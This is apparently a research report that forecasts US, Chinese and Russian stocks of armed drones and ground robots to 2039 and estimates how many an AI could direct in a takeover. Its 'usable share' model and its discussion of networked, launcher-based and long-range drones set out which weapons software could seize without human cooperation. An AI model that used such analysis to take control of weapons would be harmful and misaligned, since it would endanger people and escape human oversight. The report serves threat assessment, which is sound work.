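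The number of military humanoids is even harder to estimate. Chinese companies sell humanoid robots commercially, and an army could buy some without announcing it. In combat they have few obvious advantages over a cheaper machine with tracks. They would matter in a takeover if they could charge, arm and launch drones without human help. A few thousand that could do this reliably might matter more than the same number of armed robots. The estimates below include no humanoids in 2026, and only the high figures for 2035 allow for large numbers of them.

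### Projections to 2035

Each cell gives a central estimate, with a plausible range in brackets.

| Reusable systems | End of 2026 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American CCAs | 15 (10–30) | 150 (80–300) | 500 (250–1,000) |
| Other large American armed drones | 300 (200–400) | 350 (200–500) | 500 (250–800) |
| Small American boats | 450 (350–600) | 1,000 (400–3,000) | 1,500 (400–5,000) |
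| Medium American vessels and large uncrewed submarines | 7 (5–15) | 30 (15–60) | 65 (30–110) |
| Large Chinese combat drones | 200 (50–800) | 500 (100–2,000) | 1,000 (200–4,000) |
| Chinese uncrewed vessels and submarines | 50 (10–300) | 200 (30–1,500) | 500 (50–4,000) |
| American, Chinese and Russian ground robots | 5,000 (1,000–15,000) | 20,000 (5,000–80,000) | 75,000 (10,000–300,000) |
| Armed ground robots (included in the row above) | 500 (50–4,000) | 2,000 (250–20,000) | 7,500 (500–75,000) |

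The rows for CCAs and medium vessels have the best evidence because they start from dated plans and contracts. In the central CCA figures, the Air Force reaches 500 three years late, which would still be a better record than Replicator's or Drone Dominance's so far. In the high figure for 2035, it meets its 2032 goal and then keeps buying at a faster rate. Small boats have no comparable target, so their growth after 2026 is a guess.

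Every figure in both Chinese rows is a guess. The central figure for aircraft in 2026 assumes that China has about as many large armed drones as the United States has Reapers. Reaching 1,000 by 2035 would take about 90 new aircraft a year, plus replacements, which is well within the capacity of China's aircraft industry. Russia also has large armed drones, such as the Orion, but probably too few to change the overall count much.

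The 2026 figure for ground robots assumes that the three powers together have about as many as Ukraine, and that most of them are in Russia. In the central case, the three powers are receiving 15,000 robots a year by 2035, and each robot lasts five years in peacetime. If they bought 60,000 a year, the stock would reach 300,000. The row for armed robots assumes that one in ten has a weapon, with a range from one in 20 to one in four. That share could rise quickly, because arming a cargo robot takes little more than a turret.

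### Payload and time on station

The United States has roughly 770 reusable aircraft and vessels in these estimates. Adding them to its 30,000 expendable drones raises the total by less than 3 percent, as if they hardly mattered. Comparing what each type can carry, and for how long, gives a very different impression:

| System | Load | Time it can stay out |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | About 1.5 kg | Roughly 20 minutes |
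| Ukrainian ground robot | 200 to 300 kg | About 5 hours of driving per trip; weeks in a fixed position with resupply |
| Corsair boat | 450 kg | Probably a day or more |
| CH-9 aircraft | 490 kg | Up to 40 hours |
| Medium American vessel | One or more shipping containers | Probably weeks |

One CH-9 carries as much weight as about 330 FPV drones. If we multiply load by the hours each can stay in the air, it is equivalent to about 39,000 of them, and it can fly again the next day. The gap in weight carried is even wider at sea. The charges of 30,000 FPV drones weigh 45 tonnes, and a loaded container can weigh more than 20 tonnes, so two or three medium vessels could carry the same weight.

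Other comparisons favour the small drones. They can attack thousands of places at once, whereas one missile can destroy a CH-9 and everything it carries. FPV drones can also fly through a window, and a medium vessel can't go inland.

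## Working out how many could act without a human operator

People fly most of the drones counted so far, so the number that could fight without pilots is much smaller than the totals. The best way to start estimating it is to count the drones with AI guidance, though the evidence for that count is thin and AI guidance is only part of what matters.

### AI guidance in Ukraine and Russia

Almost no drones had AI guidance in 2024. Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones that year, and the researcher Kateryna Bondar found only 10,000, about 0.5%, that definitely used it (Breaking Defense, 2025). The software steered these drones only over the last 100 to 1,000 metres of their flight.

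Ukrainian workshops usually add guidance as a module, a small computer that fits on an existing drone and sometimes has its own camera. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* reported in late 2025 that dozens of modules were in circulation and that some had gone into thousands of drones. Fifty types in an average of 2,000 drones each, which is probably a generous estimate, would make 100,000 drones, or 2.5 percent of the four million Ukraine built that year.

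The share has certainly grown since. AI targeting spread widely among FPV drones in 2025 and mid-range drones in 2026, according to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026). One of the few counts is for the Hornet, a mid-range drone from Perennial Autonomy that can fly more than 200 km. Ukraine used over 10,000 Hornets in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). At that rate it would use about 40,000 a year, well under 1 percent of the seven million drones it is probably building.

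The overall share therefore depends on how many FPV drones have modules, and nobody has published that number. Modules are cheap enough that it could be large. The TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, costs around $50, about a tenth of the price of a drone, and more than 30 military formations use it. But in March, KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) described AI as "still mainly human-in-the-loop". In August, Kryzhanivska (2026) wrote in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that operators still controlled the overwhelming majority of missions. Both statements could still be true if many drones had terminal guidance, because the operator of a guided drone picks the target and does most of the flying. About 10 percent of Ukraine's 2026 output is a reasonable guess, with a range of 3 to 30 percent.

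There seems to be no count for Russia. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described Russian and Ukrainian developers adding limited AI features to new drones. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the same institute, told Euromaidan Press in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that Russian operators still choose the target, but drones can increasingly pursue it by themselves. She thinks Russia is behind in building an integrated battlefield database that an AI can learn from. Halving the guess for Ukraine gives 5 percent for Russia's short-range drones, with a range of 1 to 20 percent.

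Russia has also tested drones with much more autonomy. On July 6 a drone that reportedly used an experimental AI system to choose its own target killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. According to Kryzhanivska, the debris included commercial Nvidia minicomputers, and a Ukrainian expert said the system had learned in virtual reality to track particular objects, such as a petrol station. On December 2 Russia attacked Kyiv with autonomously guided drones. Kryzhanivska reported that week that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike a target without an operator, using computers that cost about $100. Such drones are still too rare to affect the 5 percent figure.

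Hit rates ought to provide a check on these guesses. If guided drones hit more often than unguided ones, the overall rate should rise with the guided share:

*overall hit rate = guided share × guided hit rate + (1 − guided share) × unguided hit rate*

The TFL-1 reportedly makes strikes up to four times as successful. Only 12 percent of FPV attacks destroyed their target, according to StrategyPage's *Ukrainian AI Drones Revolutionize Combat*, a weaker source. Guided attacks would then succeed up to 48 percent of the time. The overall rate for Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces this autumn was 43 percent. Even with guided attacks succeeding 48 percent of the time, 86 percent of all attacks would have to be guided to reach that rate, which isn't believable.

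But the 43 percent includes any hit, while the 12 percent includes only destroyed targets. The overall rate also covers bombers and fibre-optic drones, which may do better than ordinary FPV drones even without AI. The method won't work until somebody publishes hit rates for the same drone with and without a module.

Even good terminal guidance doesn't solve the harder problem of finding and selecting targets. A Ukrainian drone officer told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. Russia has also painted its aircraft and laid tyres on them to confuse image recognition. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI was improving separate tasks such as tracking and navigation, but that the systems typically didn't find, select and attack targets independently.

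### What "AI-enabled" means in Pentagon contracts

Drone Dominance, the Pentagon's program to buy small attack drones, doesn't require any AI. The call for bids for its second phase, S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), lists features of "particular interest", such as automatic target recognition, control of several drones by one operator, and software that continues a mission after the radio link fails, but states that these "are not mandatory requirements". It predicts, however, that drones with such features will beat manually flown ones in the trials, where the best scores earn the largest orders. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* also describes manual flying as the program's minimum.

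Both leading companies advertise some autonomy. Neros's drone flies itself to a target that an operator has selected, and Perennial promises "precise, autonomous engagement", according to Terrill. Perennial's phrase could mean anything from terminal guidance to choosing targets.

The orders for Neros and Perennial match the published schedule exactly. Neros earned an order for 8,000 drones by coming first in one category and another for 6,000 by coming third in the other. Perennial earned an order for 8,000 with its first place. The other winners should therefore receive the remaining 38,000 of the planned 60,000 drones. If none of those 38,000 has guidance, 37 percent of the drones in this phase are guided.

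The United States will probably hold about 30,000 attack drones at the end of 2026, and about 9,000 of them should come from this phase. If 37 to 100 percent of those 9,000 have guidance, and few older drones do, roughly 10 to 30 percent of the American stock is guided. That share is probably higher than Ukraine's, but it is only 3,000 to 9,000 drones.

Other terms in the call for bids matter more for a takeover. Every drone must have a wireless command link, which can use ordinary radio, a mobile phone network or a satellite. Of every 1,000 drones, only 450 must come with a live warhead. Another 150 come with a reusable training charge, and 400 with neither. A warhead costs $3,250, nearly as much as the drone, which may be why the Pentagon isn't buying one for each.

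### Swarms on television and in combat

On March 25, 2026, Chinese state television broadcast a full demonstration of Atlas, a system that launches a swarm of drones from trucks (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*). In a state media video, engineers at its maker, the state-owned electronics group CETC, claimed that one person can control 96 drones. They also claimed that the drones could complete a mission together with "zero signal", as Hosford reports.

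Controlling 96 drones at once isn't remarkable in itself, since Chinese companies have staged light shows in which one computer controls more than 10,000. Those drones follow preplanned paths, with good satellite navigation and nobody shooting at them. The swarm in the Atlas broadcast may be doing much more than that, but viewers can't tell how it would cope with jamming or an unexpected target, or how much of the work the one person did. One person can plausibly launch 96 drones and assign them targets, but it is unknown whether one person could manage them through a battle.

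CETC's own research institute was more cautious in September, warning in the article Liang summarises that "hundreds of drones flying together" may look impressive without being effective in combat. It considers swarms of identical drones mature and able to recover from losses and jamming. But it lists weaknesses, including spotting small targets in cluttered surroundings, adapting tactics against an enemy, and coordinating aircraft with vessels and ground vehicles. It also complains of duplicated projects and hype. A state manufacturer has little reason to invent such problems, so the list is better evidence than the video.

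Another Chinese system, Hongshan, is meant to command different types of drones, vessels and ground vehicles together. *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026) reports that Hongshan's developer planned to send commands from this month's Zhuhai airshow to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 km away. The coordination between different machines was to be simulated. This too is a staged display, but a working system of this kind would be more useful in a takeover than a larger swarm of identical drones.

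Known combat use is tiny by comparison. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian forces have flown over a hundred missions with software from the company Swarmer that lets a group of drones decide which of them strikes first. Ukraine was flying more than 11,000 drone missions of all kinds a day this spring, or about a hundred every quarter of an hour. The autonomous Russian drones that hit Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv are evidence of drones finding their own targets in combat, but not of swarming.

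The United States has had trouble even in tests. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* reports that Replicator's managers struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones. In the summer of 2025, a software glitch caused autonomous boats to collide off California, and the Pentagon paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which provided the software. That summer, prototype drones in Alaska also failed to launch, missed their targets or crashed.

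The Pentagon was still looking for this kind of software in 2026, when it invited companies to join a project called Swarm Forge (MeriTalk, *DOD Seeks Proposals for Autonomous Drone Swarm Initiative*). Its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) asked entrants to fly at least four drones at once, using software that could control models from several manufacturers. Four was the minimum for a trial, so the 24-fold gap with China's number doesn't measure the difference in capability. Mixed fleets are also harder to control, because each manufacturer may use its own radios, data formats and flight software. The Pentagon has made this problem worse by spreading its drone orders across many competing companies.

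### Why onboard autonomy is the wrong thing to count

Suppose an army has two drones. One is a basic FPV drone with no AI on board, but its control station is on a network and accepts commands from a computer. The other can find and attack tanks by itself, but is stored in a crate without its battery or warhead. If the basic drone were charged and armed, an AI could fly it immediately, but it couldn't use the more advanced drone until somebody unpacked it and fitted its battery and warhead.

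For a takeover, whether software can get a weapon to act matters more than where that software runs. A count of drones with onboard autonomy would include drones stored in crates, which someone would have to unpack, and miss drones without it that an AI could operate remotely.

Remote control leaves a drone open to jamming, though that matters little over a city where nobody has jammers. It also means the drone doesn't have to carry the computer that flies it. Developers told Euromaidan Press that a smarter onboard computer makes a drone heavier and more expensive, uses more power and leaves less room for the payload. A remote computer could run a much larger AI model to analyse the drone's video, so the poor image recognition of today's guidance modules is a bad guide to what a capable AI could do with the same drones.

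### The usable share

The usable share is the part of a stock that could act without a human operator's cooperation. It is the product of three fractions:

*usable share = armed and ready × able to be directed by software × reachable*

A weapon is armed and ready if it has a live warhead and a charged battery or full tank, and nobody needs to do anything more before launch. Software can direct a weapon that has enough autonomy or accepts commands from a computer. The weapon is reachable if those commands would get through at the time. This section treats reachability only as a number.

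Suppose an army on alert has 100,000 drones. If 70 percent are armed and ready, that leaves 70,000. If software can direct half of those, 35,000 remain, and if 30 percent of these are reachable, the army has 10,500 usable drones. The usable share is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, or about 10 percent. All three inputs are assumptions, and nobody has measured them for a real force.

The multiplication works only if each fraction describes the drones left after the previous step. Multiplying percentages of the whole stock can give a very different answer. If 30 percent of the whole stock is reachable, the usable share is 30 percent if all of those drones are armed and open to software control, but it could be close to zero if most of them are training models without warheads.

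Raising the smallest fraction to 1 would increase the usable share the most. In the example, arming every drone would raise the usable share from about 0.1 to 0.15, whereas making every drone reachable would raise it to 0.35. The reachable share can also fall suddenly. In November Kryzhanivska reported new speed restrictions on Starshield, the satellite service that some Ukrainian drones use. After three days, every mission that relied on it had reportedly failed.

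For a large force on alert in the 2030s, 0.1 is a reasonable central estimate of the usable fraction. Pessimistic and optimistic inputs (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4) give a range of about 0.01 to 0.3. The fraction for today's stocks is probably much lower, because most small drones are in storage or with units that fly them by hand. The next table gives rough figures based on the central stock estimates for the end of 2026, and every fraction in it is a guess.

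| Stock | Armed and ready | Directed by software | Reachable | Usable share | Usable weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 short-range American drones | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25% | 70 |
| 100,000 short-range Chinese drones | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25% | 250 |
| 5,000 Chinese swarm drones on trucks | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 14% | 700 |
| 400,000 short-range Russian drones | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3% | 1,200 |
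| 7,000 long-range Russian drones | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8% | 600 |

The 5,000 Chinese swarm drones include almost three times as many usable weapons as the 100,000 short-range ones, because they are built to launch from a truck under software control. A high share of Russia's long-range drones is also usable, since they can fly to coordinates that software enters. So a country could greatly increase the number of weapons an AI could use by buying a few thousand launcher-based drones, while adding hundreds of thousands of ordinary FPV drones would not change that number much.

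These numbers could rise quickly in a crisis. If American troops preparing for war fitted every live warhead that came with their drones, the armed fraction could rise from 0.05 to about 0.45. That would raise the usable number from 70 to about 630 without any new drones.

### What could raise or lower the share

Jamming is the strongest pressure to make weapons more autonomous, and the computers this requires are now cheap. But a drone that can finish an attack without a radio link may be impossible to redirect after launch, so jamming could raise the share of drones that software can direct while lowering the share that can be reached in flight.

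The shortage of drone pilots also favors autonomy. Ukraine's army is running out of soldiers, and Russia's Rubicon drone unit has made killing Ukrainian drone operators a priority. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press in April that autonomy would let one operator strike several targets at once. The developer expected both sides to use autonomy more widely within 18 months, or by about October 2027. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year.

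Centralized command could make more drones reachable. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would put more drones under one headquarters, and according to S2MARTS, later phases of Drone Dominance may require drones to connect to the tablets and phones that troops already use for battlefield data. Such connections make drones more useful to their owners, but also make it easier for one piece of software to direct many of them.

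Fibre-optic control works against this, because a drone whose only link is its cable can take commands only from its own control station. About 32 percent of Ukrainian drones and 24 percent of Russian ones use fibre, according to StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026), though the site gives no source for these figures. American fibre drones will lower the share less, because the Pentagon requires them to have a second way to communicate.

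Scattered storage may matter even more. Ukrainian combat units pick many of their own drones through a state marketplace, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). So hundreds of units hold different models with different radios and software, and people have to fetch and arm each drone. A peacetime army with a few large depots and a few standard models would be easier to supply, but its drones would also be easier to use all at once.

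In China, the army's reluctance to delegate could keep the share low. Since July 30 the newspaper PLA Daily has published at least four articles favouring more freedom for frontline commanders, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). One commentary argued that troops in recent wars had missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level". It proposed that a unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat, but that large operations should stay under central command. Within each unit, the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar, and a party committee supervises the biggest decisions.

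An army that is reluctant to let a captain open fire without permission seems unlikely to let a drone do so. Each layer of approval also adds people who could refuse an order. But party leaders who distrust junior officers might welcome software that carries out headquarters' orders directly, which is roughly what Hongshan is for. The PLA's usable share could then rise even if it still refused to delegate to its officers.

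## Projecting stocks to 2030, 2035 and 2039

Under the stock rule, steady purchases in peacetime bring a country's stock to a stable level, which depends on three numbers:

*steady stock = planned purchases a year × delivery ratio × useful life*

A country that plans to buy a million drones a year, receives them all and can keep each for three years ends up with three million. With a delivery ratio of 0.3, it ends up with 900,000.

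The stock reaches that level after one useful life. If short-range drones last two years, the stock at the end of 2030 will consist of drones delivered in 2029 and 2030, and will include none of today's drones. For these projections, today's stocks are useful mainly as evidence of how fast each country buys.

Late deliveries matter less over a decade than over a few months. If orders stay level, a factory that always delivers a year late eventually supports the same stock as a punctual one, and only drones that never arrive lower the steady level. The Pentagon's cut of about 40 percent to its Drone Dominance goal, which late factories did not cause, is an example of such a loss. When orders are growing, lateness does reduce the stock, because this year's deliveries come from an earlier, smaller order. The ratios used below cover both late deliveries and drones that never arrive.

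### Nine cases

The table applies the formula to expendable attack drones. For each date, the purchase figure is a yearly average over the period in which the drones still usable at that date would have been bought. Every case assumes no wartime use in that period, so the Russian cases assume that the war in Ukraine ends before 2029, or before 2028 in the high case.

| Case | Planned purchases a year (for 2030 / 2035 / 2039) | Delivery ratio | Useful life | Stock, end of 2030 | Stock, end of 2035 | Stock, end of 2039 |
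|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, low | 100,000 throughout | 0.3 | 1 year | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| US, central | 300,000 / 600,000 / 1 million | 0.5 | 2 years | 300,000 | 600,000 | 1 million |
| US, high | 1 million / 2 million / 3 million | 0.5 for 2030, then 0.8 | 3 years | 1.5 million | 4.8 million | 7.2 million |
| China, low | 50,000 throughout | 0.5 | 1 year | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
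| China, central | 300,000 / 700,000 / 1 million | 0.7 | 2 years | 420,000 | 980,000 | 1.4 million |
| China, high | 2 million / 4 million / 6 million | 0.9 | 3 years | 5.4 million | 10.8 million | 16.2 million |
| Russia, low | 200,000 throughout | 0.5 | 1 year | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Russia, central | 1.5 million / 1 million / 1 million | 0.7 | 2 years | 2.1 million | 1.4 million | 1.4 million |
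| Russia, high | 4 million throughout | 0.9 | 3 years | 10.8 million | 10.8 million | 10.8 million |

The purchase figures are judgments. In the central American case, the United States receives about 150,000 drones a year around 2030, roughly three times the rate of summer 2026. Harper reports that the fourth Gauntlet, expected about a year after the second, will be the last, so purchases in 2029 and 2030 depend on budgets that Congress hasn't passed yet. In the low case, the Pentagon keeps planning to buy drones at about the Drone Dominance rate but receiving less than a third of what it plans.

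For China, the central 2030 figure is about 50 drones for every infantry squad in the army's combined-arms brigades. The delivery ratio of 0.7 is a guess, because China has the parts but there is no public record of how many of the drones it orders arrive. In the high case for 2030, the army receives 1.8 million drones a year, about a third of what Chinese civilian factories probably make now.

Russia's central estimate is the only one of the three that falls over time. In that estimate, Russia still produces drones at about a fifth of its present rate in 2029 and 2030, enough to give it far more than the other two. Its purchases then shrink as the war recedes into the past. If Russia is still fighting in 2030, it will probably hold only about a month's output, or roughly 400,000 to 600,000 drones.

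The three countries' central figures add up to 2.8 million drones in 2030, 3 million in 2035 and 3.8 million in 2039. For 2039, the low figures add up to 155,000 and the high figures to 34 million. All three countries are unlikely to land on their low figures, or all on their high ones, by chance, but they watch each other, and an arms race could push all three stocks up together.

If each country uses up a tenth of its deliveries in training, every stock in the table falls by 10 percent, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

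Long-range drones add little to totals that include millions of FPV drones, but they last longer and software can direct a larger share of them. With a five-year life, Chinese purchases of 10,000 a year would give 50,000 by 2035, and American purchases of 5,000 a year would give 25,000. If Russia kept making long-range drones at a fifth of its present rate, it would have about 80,000. Long-range drones could still make up more than half of the weapons that an AI could use in peacetime. If about 8 percent of America's long-range drones were usable, as is the case for Russia's today, 25,000 of them would supply 2,000 usable weapons. At today's usable share for America's short-range drones, a quarter of one percent, 600,000 of those would supply 1,500.

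### Whether they could pay for it

A million drones would cost $3 billion at $3,000 each, or $5 billion at the Pentagon's recent prices. RTTNews' *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More* (2026) puts the Drone Dominance budget at $1.1 billion, which is $5,500 for each of the 200,000 drones now planned if the whole budget is spent on them.

In the central case for 2035, the United States receives 300,000 drones a year. They would cost $1.5 billion, and a live warhead for each would add almost $1 billion at the current price of $3,250. In the high case for 2039, it receives 2.4 million drones a year. If the price fell to $3,000 per drone, the drones and their warheads would cost about $15 billion a year, only 1.4 percent of the $1.1 trillion in the Senate's current Pentagon spending bill.

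China and Russia would pay much less per drone. In China's high case for 2039, it receives 5.4 million drones a year, which at $1,000 each would cost about 2 percent of its current official defence budget. Russia's 3.6 million would cost $1.8 billion at $500 each. The price of the drones therefore doesn't rule out any of these cases, though budget politics could still prevent any of them.

### Motors, magnets, batteries and cameras

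Most American drone companies don't publish their manufacturing capacity, according to CSET's *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market*, so nobody can add up what they could build, though parts are easier to check.

A typical small attack drone needs four electric motors. On June 30, 2026, the US Army opened a motor line at Tobyhanna, a depot in Pennsylvania. It can make 1,500 motors a day, enough for 375 drones, according to Breaking Defense. The US Army's *New Army capability advances DOW drone initiatives* puts its capacity at more than 500,000 motors a year, enough for about 125,000 drones. That one line could almost supply the central American case for 2030. The 1.6 million drones a year in the high case for 2035 would take 13 such lines. Each line needs only five to 15 operators, according to Aerospace America, so fewer than 200 people could run all 13.

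Circuit cards, which handle video, navigation and motor speed, seem to be in shorter supply. A second Tobyhanna line makes 90,000 to 150,000 a year, enough for 45,000 to 150,000 drones if each needs one or two cards.

The harder problem with motors is the magnets inside them. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* estimates that each small motor contains 5 to 15 grams of neodymium magnet, so a million four-motor drones need 20 to 60 tonnes. The United States uses about 50,000 tons of permanent magnets a year, according to a Fox News opinion piece, so a million drones would need only around a tenth of one percent of that.

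But China makes about 90 percent of the world's sintered magnets, the kind these motors use. As of May 2026, the United States had two qualified producers, according to Adamas Intelligence's *Pentagon splits sole-source NdFeB orders between E-VAC and Noveon*. Drone makers also compete with carmakers and other buyers for magnets from outside China. In early 2026, S&P Global quoted a prediction that securing magnets would be the biggest challenge for Western drone production over the following 6 to 12 months.

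A new plant could largely remove this limit. MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, is building a $1.3 billion magnet factory in Texas with the Pentagon. Manufacturing Dive reports that drone and motor makers will be able to reserve enough of its output for up to two million drones a year. The factory is due to open in 2028. If it opens on time and reaches that rate within a few years, magnets won't prevent the high American case for 2035, though the high case for 2039 would need somewhat more of them. But companies that reserve capacity aren't committed to buying, so the two million figure is weak evidence of demand.

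Batteries also need little material. A typical FPV battery stores about 0.15 to 0.2 kilowatt-hours, so the batteries for a million drones hold about as much energy as those of 2,500 electric cars. The difficulty is again the source of the materials. China processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70 percent of its graphite for battery anodes, according to CSIS. In 2024 China stopped battery exports to the American drone maker Skydio, which then had to ration batteries, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

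From January 1, 2028, American law bars the Pentagon from buying battery materials that come from China. An opinion piece in Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that manufacturers need 18 to 24 months to qualify a new component, so companies that hadn't begun by mid-2026 will probably miss the deadline. CEPA cites an estimate that the United States would need at least five years to build enough capacity to meet military demand for lithium iron phosphate batteries, a common type. Not every drone uses them, but this is a good reason to expect delivery problems in 2028 and 2029. It is also why the high American case has a delivery ratio of only 0.5 for 2030.

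The supply of cameras affects what drones can do more than how many there are. Ordinary daylight cameras are cheap and use the same kind of sensor as a phone. But according to CSIS, the infrared detectors used on larger drones come from a handful of Western factories that take years to expand. Small drones can use cheaper thermal sensors, but even Ukraine makes few of its own. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* reports that the country makes only 14 percent of the thermal cameras and electric motors for its FPV drones, and 25 percent of the flight controllers. A shortage of thermal cameras could leave a country with many drones that can't see at night.

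On August 5, 2026, China tightened its export controls. Drones and key parts on its control list now face strict case-by-case review before export to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). The direct effect on the Pentagon should be small, since its drones already can't legally contain most of these parts. But civilian companies can use them, and those that lose their Chinese suppliers will compete with the Pentagon's contractors for scarce alternatives.

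RUSI (2025), a British defence think tank, found that China was tightening exports of small-drone parts to Ukraine while more of them flowed to Russia. The extra parts make it easier for Russia to reach the stocks in its central and high cases, but Beijing could cut those stocks sharply by stopping the supply.

The US government is trying to ease American companies' shortage of drone parts. Roblin reports an $800 million government loan to Performance Drone Works, an Alabama company, to mass-produce parts. SkyFoundry, the Army's in-house drone program, was meant to make more than 10,000 drones a month by late 2026, but Adamas Intelligence reports that it has switched to making critical parts instead of complete drones. The switch was probably sensible given the shortage, but it makes the 10,000-a-month figure another American target that forecasters should not take at face value.

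### The talks with carmakers

In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon was talking to General Motors, Ford, the Canadian parts maker Magna and other manufacturers about drone production. The manufacturers would supply drone companies with motors, actuators, sensors and other parts, according to a Reuters summary in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon eyes automotive giants to expand US military drone production*. Nobody has signed a deal, and car executives have reacted in different ways.

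Carmakers could in principle end the motor shortage, but the motors GM is considering would add little to the stocks in the table. A million drones need only four million motors, while American factories build around ten million vehicles a year and a modern car contains dozens of small electric motors. However, *Pentagon in Talks With GM and Ford to Mass-Produce Military Drones* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the motors GM is considering are closer in size to those in a riding lawn mower. They would be far too big for an FPV drone, though they might suit heavy bomber drones or ground robots.

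The companies also have reasons to hesitate. *Pentagon reportedly in talks with GM, Ford* (Betz, 2026) notes that profit margins are one obstacle. Zhang Guoxi, a Chinese academic, lists others in a commentary summarised by ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Scholar Says Pentagon Talks With Automakers Expose Structural Strain* (2026). Carmakers need their engineers to compete in electric cars, may not want customers to associate them with weapons, and can't be sure that the next administration will keep buying. The commentary appeared in the state-affiliated Global Times, which has an incentive to dwell on American weakness, but these are ordinary commercial worries. The last seems especially strong, because Todd Harrison and Congress have already given drone suppliers good reason to doubt the Pentagon's budget plans.

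If a carmaker signed in 2027 and then needed two years to qualify its parts, the first useful deliveries would come in 2029. A deal would therefore add little to the 2030 stock, though it could make the higher cases for 2035 much more likely.

### From stocks to usable weapons

The next table multiplies the central stocks by a usable share of 0.1, with a range from 0.01 to 0.3.

| Usable drones, forces on alert | End of 2030 | End of 2035 | End of 2039 |
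|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30,000 (3,000–90,000) | 60,000 (6,000–180,000) | 100,000 (10,000–300,000) |
| China | 42,000 (4,000–130,000) | 98,000 (10,000–290,000) | 140,000 (14,000–420,000) |
| Russia | 210,000 (21,000–630,000) | 140,000 (14,000–420,000) | 140,000 (14,000–420,000) |

These figures are for forces on alert. The numbers would be much lower in ordinary peacetime. Armies have good reason not to keep stored drones charged, since lithium batteries wear out faster when kept fully charged.

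The usable share is likely to fall as the stock grows, because a country with seven million drones would probably keep most of them in reserve. Multiplying the highest stock by the highest share, which gives 2.2 million usable drones for the United States in 2039, would therefore also be a mistake.

To see which input matters most, we can change one at a time in the central American case for 2035, which has 60,000 usable drones:

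| Input | Range tried | Usable drones | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable share | 0.01 to 0.3 | 6,000 to 180,000 | 30 |
| Planned purchases a year | 100,000 to 2 million | 10,000 to 200,000 | 20 |
| Useful life | 1 to 3 years | 30,000 to 90,000 | 3 |
| Delivery ratio | 0.3 to 0.8 | 36,000 to 96,000 | 2.7 |

The size of the stock depends far more on purchases than on any other input. The number of weapons an AI could use depends on the usable share even more than on purchases. The delivery ratio matters least, although it has the best evidence, so better data on late deliveries would hardly narrow the range. A single reliable figure for how many drones an army keeps charged and armed, or how many accept commands over a network, would narrow it much more.

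### Published forecasts

There seems to be no public forecast of any great power's drone stock in the 2030s. The nearest thing is a US Army purchasing goal. Defense-Aerospace's *U.S. Army Expands Drone Buying Plan With Goal of One Million Systems* (2025) reports that the Army wants to be buying more than a million drones a year by 2028. If all of these were delivered and each lasted two years, the Army would have over two million by the end of 2030, about seven times this report's central estimate for all the American services. Most of the gap comes from the estimate's assumption that the Army will still be far short of its goal by then, which could be wrong.

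The same article reports that Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll thinks Chinese output is probably more than double that of Russia and Ukraine combined. The article puts those two countries at about four million drones each in 2024, so China would be making more than 16 million a year. That is more than twice the highest estimate based on export figures, though Driscoll may have been counting toys and other very small drones. If the higher figure is right, China could reach its high case more easily, but this wouldn't change how many drones the PLA has bought.

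Forecasts from market-research firms deserve the least weight. They usually predict revenue, which depends as much on price as on the number of units sold, and each firm defines the market differently. Manufacturing Dive cites one firm, Drone Intelligence, that valued China's drone market at $15.6 billion in 2025, while Burke and Grumbach put Chinese civil drone production at nearly $26 billion for the same year. Both figures may be correct for what they cover, but neither can be converted into a number of armed drones.

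### What a great-power war would do

A large war would first use up the stock. At Ukraine's estimated rate of use in October 2026, the central estimate of 600,000 for the American stock in 2035 would last about five or six weeks. Quwa's *Every Drone-Producing Nation Needs China* gives a lower figure for Ukraine of 9,000 FPV drones a day, and at that rate the stock would last a little over two months.

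Many drones could survive a war over Taiwan because FPV drones can't fly across the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 km wide at its narrowest. The long-range drones might be gone within days while most of the short-range ones stayed in storage, unless one side landed an army or carried the drones close by ship.

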